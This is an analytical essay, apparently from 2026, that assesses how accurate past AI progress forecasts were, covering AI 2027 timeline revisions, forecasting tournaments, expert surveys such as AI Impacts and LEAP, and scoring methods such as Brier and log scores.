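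Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast but faster than the earlier trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and GPT-5 had reached a little over two.

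At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Its predicted dates had moved later during 2025.

### The revision of November 2026

The timelines then became shorter again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. By August his median was November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) also regraded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's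 pace.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, this had been one of the measures on which reality was behind the scenario.

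All of them now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The revision also exposed a failed forecast. Less than three months earlier, the group had published a model of AI progress that, even with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, that forecast scores −4.6 bits or worse, compared with −3.6 for the 8% Christiano had given to an Olympiad gold medal. The group kept the model but used only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group calls its ideas about why the model failed preliminary, which is a good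 reason to give the February date less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

Outsiders can't check the key estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Cotra (2026) had not seen the redacted parts, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* she read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

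Naam disputes the forecasts using OpenAI and Google figures on their internal work. By Naam's calculation, *AI 2027* implied that the tasks AI completes with 80% success would by now be more than 100 times longer than they are in either company's own research. The scenario could therefore be far ahead of events on this measure even if it is five months behind them on another. Naam's comparison is closer to daily work, but METR was trying to measure a whole company's rate of progress, which could double even if agents still fail at most long assignments.

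### Why most graded predictions were too high

The researcher Jessica Taylor has reviewed other people's AI predictions each year since 2023, and her results seem to contradict the underestimates. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she found that the predictions about 2025 that she could grade "mostly overestimate AI capabilities advances". Of these twelve predictions, nine overestimated progress, one was partly right, one was correct, and one, her own, underestimated progress.

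Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample. She set an email reminder whenever she came across a prediction with a date, and *2023 in AI predictions* compiles most of those reminders. She prefers specific claims about the near future because she can grade them sooner. A commenter complained in 2023 that the list was full of people who expected general AI soon. Taylor replied that long timelines seemed to be the default view, so fewer people stated them as specific predictions, and she added several sceptics. The commenter pointed out that experts who gave general AI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2027 had also made falsifiable claims.

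A sample like this can contain mostly overestimates even when most people underestimate progress. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will pass a milestone. Ten expect it within a year, 20 expect it in the six months after that, and 70 expect it later. It happens at 18 months. After one year, a reviewer checking the predictions that have come due will find only ten, all too early. The 70 people who expected it too late won't appear in the review.

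Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor included this prediction in her list and marked it false. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came nine months after McLau's deadline and before Todd's. McLau's Brier score is 0.36 and Todd's is 0.86, where lower is better, but only McLau's forecast appears among the failures in a review of 2025.

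Many of the other claims were so extreme that they would have failed at almost any plausible speed of AI progress. One was that the agent Manus, given six more months, would replace half of all white-collar jobs. Another was Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any single human. Cotra's figures, by contrast, were medians, and outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's medians about half the time.

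Whether forecasts were too high or too low also depends on the year. Cotra and the AI Futures Project also overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, so they largely agree with Taylor about that year. The clearest underestimates were for 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

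Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. If so, a review after one year would mark many of their predictions false, and some of those would come true within the next six months.

Taylor's own incorrect forecast was about a word puzzle. A model had to write 20 words in which exactly two words appeared twice in a row and exactly two others appeared three times in a row. One answer starts "cat cat dog dog sun sun sun sea sea sea" and continues with ten different words. In 2023 Taylor thought that models might solve this exact prompt by July 2025, but that they would probably still fail some similar puzzle that people find easy. Paul Christiano replied that the failures came from prompting and training that developers could fix, and gave a 70% chance that a model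 would solve a related puzzle with a four-by-four grid of letters by the end of 2024. Taylor kept seven more puzzles private and predicted that the best model would solve fewer than half of the eight. She wrote that if she was wrong, she might conclude that progress was 1.6 times as fast as she had thought. She later marked her original prediction false and attributed the error to reasoning models.

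### Seven out of seven

In March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions about that year's AI. At the end of the year, Marcus judged that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described 2024 better:

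| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's opposite | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Little pressure to cut prices | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leaders safe from competitors | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 |
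| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost none, or among the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or a different number of winners | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought a fair judge might give 4, but that 5 would be a stretch.

The second prediction can be scored either way. OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024, so the words in brackets came true. But o1 and o3 appeared that year, and the training method behind them later produced models that could prove open conjectures, so "a massive advance" describes 2024 better than "no massive advance". If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, the words in brackets would have been false too, unless people had found the model disappointing.

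Marcus replied that Habryka's reading was biased and that one could find fault with anyone's predictions this way. He said that nearly everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he deserved credit for naming an explicit measure and being right about it. The record partly supports him. In January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would come out before 2025. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that it wouldn't would have beaten the market by log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.24) ≈ 1.7 bits. Marcus gave no probability, so nobody can calculate how much credit he earned. That credit is for predicting a release date, not for predicting that progress would stall.

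Marcus's defence also works for some of the other items. He predicted 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level, and Habryka counted more than 20. Marcus said that there were only about two when he made the prediction, and that people were surprised he expected so many. He had the direction right, and "at least 7" would have been correct. On profits, Habryka included the chip maker Nvidia, while Marcus had meant the companies that build models.

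Checking a prediction against its opposite is useful because it reveals when a claim sounds right only because it is vague. But the result depends on how the critic words the opposite. Habryka's version of the opposite of modest adoption included adoption among the fastest in US history. He judged that this had happened, on the grounds that every large company was trying to use AI. Marcus objected that trying a product isn't the same as adopting it. Nobody could know after one year whether the adoption would last.

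Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025, grouped by high, medium and low confidence but again without probabilities. Taylor marked as correct the prediction about the tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage. Marcus also predicted that "reasoning flubs" would continue to haunt generative AI, a prediction that a single mistake could make true. With low confidence, he suggested that there might still be no "GPT-5 level" model, this time defining the term as a huge leap across the board "as judged by community consensus". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August, but under this definition the name was no longer enough to settle the prediction. Marcus didn't say how to measure the consensus.

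## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

People who publish their own predictions choose the questions, and many also judge whether they were right. Surveys and tournaments put the same questions to many people and ask for numerical forecasts. On reasoning tasks, these organised forecasts have sometimes been no more accurate than informal ones, and professionals competing for prize money made one of the worst misses. This suggests that loose wording and lenient marking are not the main problem with informal forecasts.

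### MATH in June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose research group had built the MATH benchmark, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. He asked forecasters to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether the results fell within the range they had thought likely.

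| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted a rise of about 6 points, but the actual rise was 43 points. Planned Obsolescence reports that they thought any score above 20% was extremely unlikely. They had expected a little over 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt considered surprisingly fast, and a model reached that level three years early. The record score was published on the day of the forecast's deadline. If it had been published a day later, the forecast would have looked far more accurate, even though the forecasters' knowledge of AI would have been the same.

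Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast distribution could be, which may have made some forecasts look too confident. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the limit might have mattered for MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 without such a limit. The 50.3% score reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given roughly a three-in-four chance that scores would still be lower in 2026.

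The forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, because the only MATH scores in 2021 came from GPT-2 with extra training and from GPT-3 answering without a chain of thought. The benchmark's creators found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. They were right, but better methods arrived within months, and the model that scored 50.3% used a chain of thought. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how quickly models had improved on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters who started from such cases would still have thought 50% on MATH unlikely, but not nearly impossible.

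Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the contestants had. In mid-2022 he published forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results are too few to show that he had become well calibrated, but by then he had seen what models could do when they wrote out their steps.

At Steinhardt's request, Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted that models would score 30% on MATH in July 2025. Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic. Models passed 30% in June 2022. In July 2025 Wei, who had by then joined OpenAI and helped build its model, announced that the model had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He recalled his old forecast in the same announcement.

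### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The organizers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, because they also wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

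By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
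| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the four outcomes together about 65 times as much probability, a lead of 6 bits in log score. That overstates the difference in skill, because all four questions depend on how fast language models improve. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the four questions provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

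The Olympiad question lets us compare the tournament directly with an informal forecast. In his bet with Yudkowsky, Christiano had put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 8%, almost the same as the tournament's experts. Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.9 bits better than the experts' forecast and log₂(16 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 2.8 bits better than the superforecasters'. But Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a question on which they disagreed, whereas the tournament's participants had to answer the questions the organisers chose.

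Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Other questions must therefore have offset the experts' lead on AI, and the climate questions show one way this could have happened. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for language models but less accurate for green technology.

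Educated members of the public did much worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good overall score in this tournament is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting AI, where much had changed.

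The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. Taking the median helps when people err in different directions, but it can't correct an error that nearly all of them share, such as underestimating language models.

Assumptions about spending may have contributed to that shared error. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Someone who expects little growth in spending will also expect modest growth in ability. A reader who checked the full results found that the experts had started much higher and lowered their estimates after discussion, while the superforecasters had raised theirs by a smaller amount. If Cotra was right, discussion made the experts' forecast worse.

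The organisers had hoped to learn whose views about long-term risk deserve more trust, but they found no reliable relationship between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Five benchmarks in one year

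The survey that Cotra answered in December 2024 had 421 participants, and the organisers at AI Digest ranked them by accuracy. Most had found it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and expecting rapid change. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They had to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025:

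| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
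| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

By the same measure, the Hypermind forecasters had predicted 13% of the rise on MATH. The new survey did far better, overestimating some results and underestimating others. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it, so that forecast was less accurate than it first appeared. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and other models of the time might have scored higher.

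The forecasters' written reasons help explain the Cybench miss. Many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. Some argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters had good reasons to expect more than 80.9%, including the effort companies were putting into that test. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the models it had run, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

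People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest, but were not more accurate. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone who doubts that benchmarks measure what matters can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that general AI is decades away.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. The median forecasts of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving an average Brier score of 0.26. The weapons forecast accounted for most of that error. Many participants had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave enough help to someone with basic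 training, and it rose for that reason. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion, while actual revenue was $30.4 billion, an error similar to Cotra's.

### Why the shorter forecast did better

The tournament's participants had to look almost three years ahead, and the AI Digest participants about one. A mistake about the rate of progress has longer to accumulate over three years. Suppose a model scores 10% on a benchmark whose scores follow the curve in Epoch AI's index, with k = 1. A forecaster expects its ability to rise by one unit a year, but it rises by 1.5:

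| | Forecast score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 23% | 33% |
| After three years | 69% | 91% |

The forecaster is 10 points too low after one year and 22 points too low after three, with the same mistake about the rate.

A longer period also gives developers more time to find new methods. Reasoning models arrived between the tournament and its deadlines, and nobody could have predicted their effect from the 2022 scores. Participants in the AI Digest survey already knew about o1. The o3 announcement, which included a jump in the FrontierMath score, came while the survey was open, and the organisers later updated the starting figures. The accurate median of 40% therefore combines forecasts from people who had to foresee that jump with forecasts from people who already knew about it.

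A short horizon doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The Hypermind forecast for June 2022 covered less than a year and missed by more than any of the five forecasts for 2025. Its starting point was also recent, but came from models answering in a way that developers soon abandoned. The 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from several models that already used the main new method. They were also unusually optimistic, which may have offset the caution that had misled other forecasters.

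The two exercises are hard to compare exactly because the published figures for the tournament are the probabilities participants gave to the outcomes, while those for the AI Digest survey are medians. A median can be close to the result even when respondents were far too confident or not confident enough.

### The right number of milestones

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from transcribing speech to folding laundry. The researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of trying. Rethink Priorities scored the answers in February 2023 and estimated that ten tasks had become feasible, compared with about nine that the researchers had expected by then. The forecasts had a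 Brier score of 0.21.

The score would have been worse if every forecast had been later or earlier by the same factor:

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

This counts against a general rule that experts underestimate AI. But the researchers were much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would be reached, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

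Part of the problem is the scoring method, which rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Even so, the researchers tended to expect language milestones too late and game and robotics milestones too soon. Of the 24 milestones that the method counted as 10% forecasts, six had happened. Four of these involved language or code: writing good Python, explaining its own play in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The other two were transcribing speech and making a video from a photograph. Of the seven milestones counted as 50% forecasts, four had not happened: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. The errors in the two directions roughly cancelled in the total.

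The standard for meeting some milestones was subjective. One milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Rethink Priorities did not count it as met, although readers thought ChatGPT could write such an essay. The reviewer had a history teacher grade a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and the teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The reviewer later thought that GPT-4 would meet the standard.

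The scoring in 2023 also came too early to test two of the forecasts properly. The researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within 35 years, or by 2051. They allowed 50 years for AI to come up with theorems and prove them at the level of the best journals. In 2023 both forecasts counted in the researchers' favour because neither event had happened. Now that AI systems have scored full marks at the Olympiad and solved open problems that occupied mathematicians for decades, both dates look far too late.

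The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When respondents were asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When respondents were asked for the probability that this would happen within ten years, the median was 27.5%, rather than the 50% implied by the first answer. The same survey can therefore look too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on which answers a reviewer scores.

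AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The experts did worse this time, according to Planned Obsolescence. They expected AI to take years to write a high-school essay or to answer easy factual questions better than an expert could, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The 2016 survey covered many kinds of AI, so slow progress in robotics could offset fast progress in language, but this could not happen when the questions were mainly about language models.

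### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel called LEAP since the summer of 2025. The panel includes more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Few of the forecasts have reached their deadlines, but progress has already exceeded some of them.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the forecast for 2030.

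The set had only 15 problems, however, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models combined. The jump in the best score therefore exaggerates the gain in what AI as a whole could do, but the experts had been asked to forecast the best single score, and their forecasts were much too low.

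In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists predicted METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If METR's new tasks follow its usual curve, the 27-hour horizon it reported in November for 50% success corresponds to about 5.5 hours at 80%, and all three medians would be too low.

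Superforecasters no longer look more cautious than experts about AI. They expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

### A solved problem that counts as unsolved

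LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows how much can depend on resolution criteria. In August and September 2025, the panel's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially assisting in solving one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

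The 2027 forecast will nevertheless almost certainly resolve to no. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this rule and explained to Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that a solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027. He therefore put the probability at only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

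Mayland's Brier score for 2027 will be better than the median expert's, 0.0004 against 0.01, because Mayland read the rules. The 2030 forecast is a better test of judgment about AI. If the institute accepts the solution in time, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.64. Acceptance by then isn't certain, because the only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication.

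Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it near the predicted date. Some of these panellists also argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be checked.

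Many forecasters who gave low probabilities thought that such problems require deep new concepts and that language models can only apply known techniques. They may have been partly right about how models work, since the solution built on a strategy that two mathematicians had devised, but they were wrong to assume that this would prevent a model from solving the problem. Others gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule or because people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. A low forecast could therefore reflect doubts about AI or the details of the rules, and the median doesn't distinguish the two.

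An unusual kind of question asks panellists to predict how other people will judge the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported one such result as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected this after readers objected. If panellists expect 30% of their colleagues to say that progress was rapid, they don't necessarily think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress.

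### Predicting a model that already exists

All of these forecasts combine a guess about how fast AI will improve with a guess about which tasks are hard for it. Carlini's online game about GPT-4 requires only the second guess, because GPT-4 had already been released. Players are scored by log loss, which is the log score with natural logarithms and the sign reversed, so lower is better. A player who answers 50% every time gets 0.69.

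The average loss was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. The two exceptions were a question about "the capital of Paris" and one about a standard method in calculus. Players did worst on questions about writing "hello" in ASCII art (an average loss of 2.39) and finding the best move in noughts and crosses (2.22). The average across all questions on Carlini's results page is 1.40, which is what someone would get by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 25%.

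Players may have been wrong less often than three times out of four, because confident mistakes raise the average loss sharply. If 80% of players are right about a question, 20% are wrong, and all of them are 99.9% sure, the wrong ones lose 6.9 each and the right ones almost nothing, so the average is about 1.4. That is worse than a constant answer of 50% would score, even though most players picked the right side. Carlini also chose the questions and invited readers to send in ones that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so players would probably have done better on ordinary requests.

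Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, admits to a similar mistake. Around 2021, Carlini was fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next token would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance and to change their mind if a model crosses it. Carlini's own forecast was deliberately wide. Carlini would not be surprised if models surpassed experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. The Hypermind forecasters would have lost much less on MATH with distributions that wide. But a forecast that allows for nearly everything gives little guidance about what to prepare for, and it earns a worse log score than a narrower forecast that turns out to be right.

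Most people predict a model's abilities when they decide whether to use it for a task, usually after seeing it succeed or fail at something else. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make these predictions the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of people making them across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench. The predictions were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern.

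A stronger model can leave users worse off if its success on one task leads them to overestimate it on another. Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so that using a model is worthwhile only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A user who sees a weak model fail at an easy question might guess that it would be right 70% of the time on a related task, and do the work without it. After seeing a stronger model solve a hard problem, the same user might guess 95% and use it. If the stronger model is actually right 80% of the time, the user loses an average of 9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 1 point per use, whereas they lose nothing by not using the weak model.

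These numbers are invented, but Vafa and colleagues found the same effect in their data. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. The study's participants could see how a model had done on related questions, which people forecasting an unreleased model can't do.
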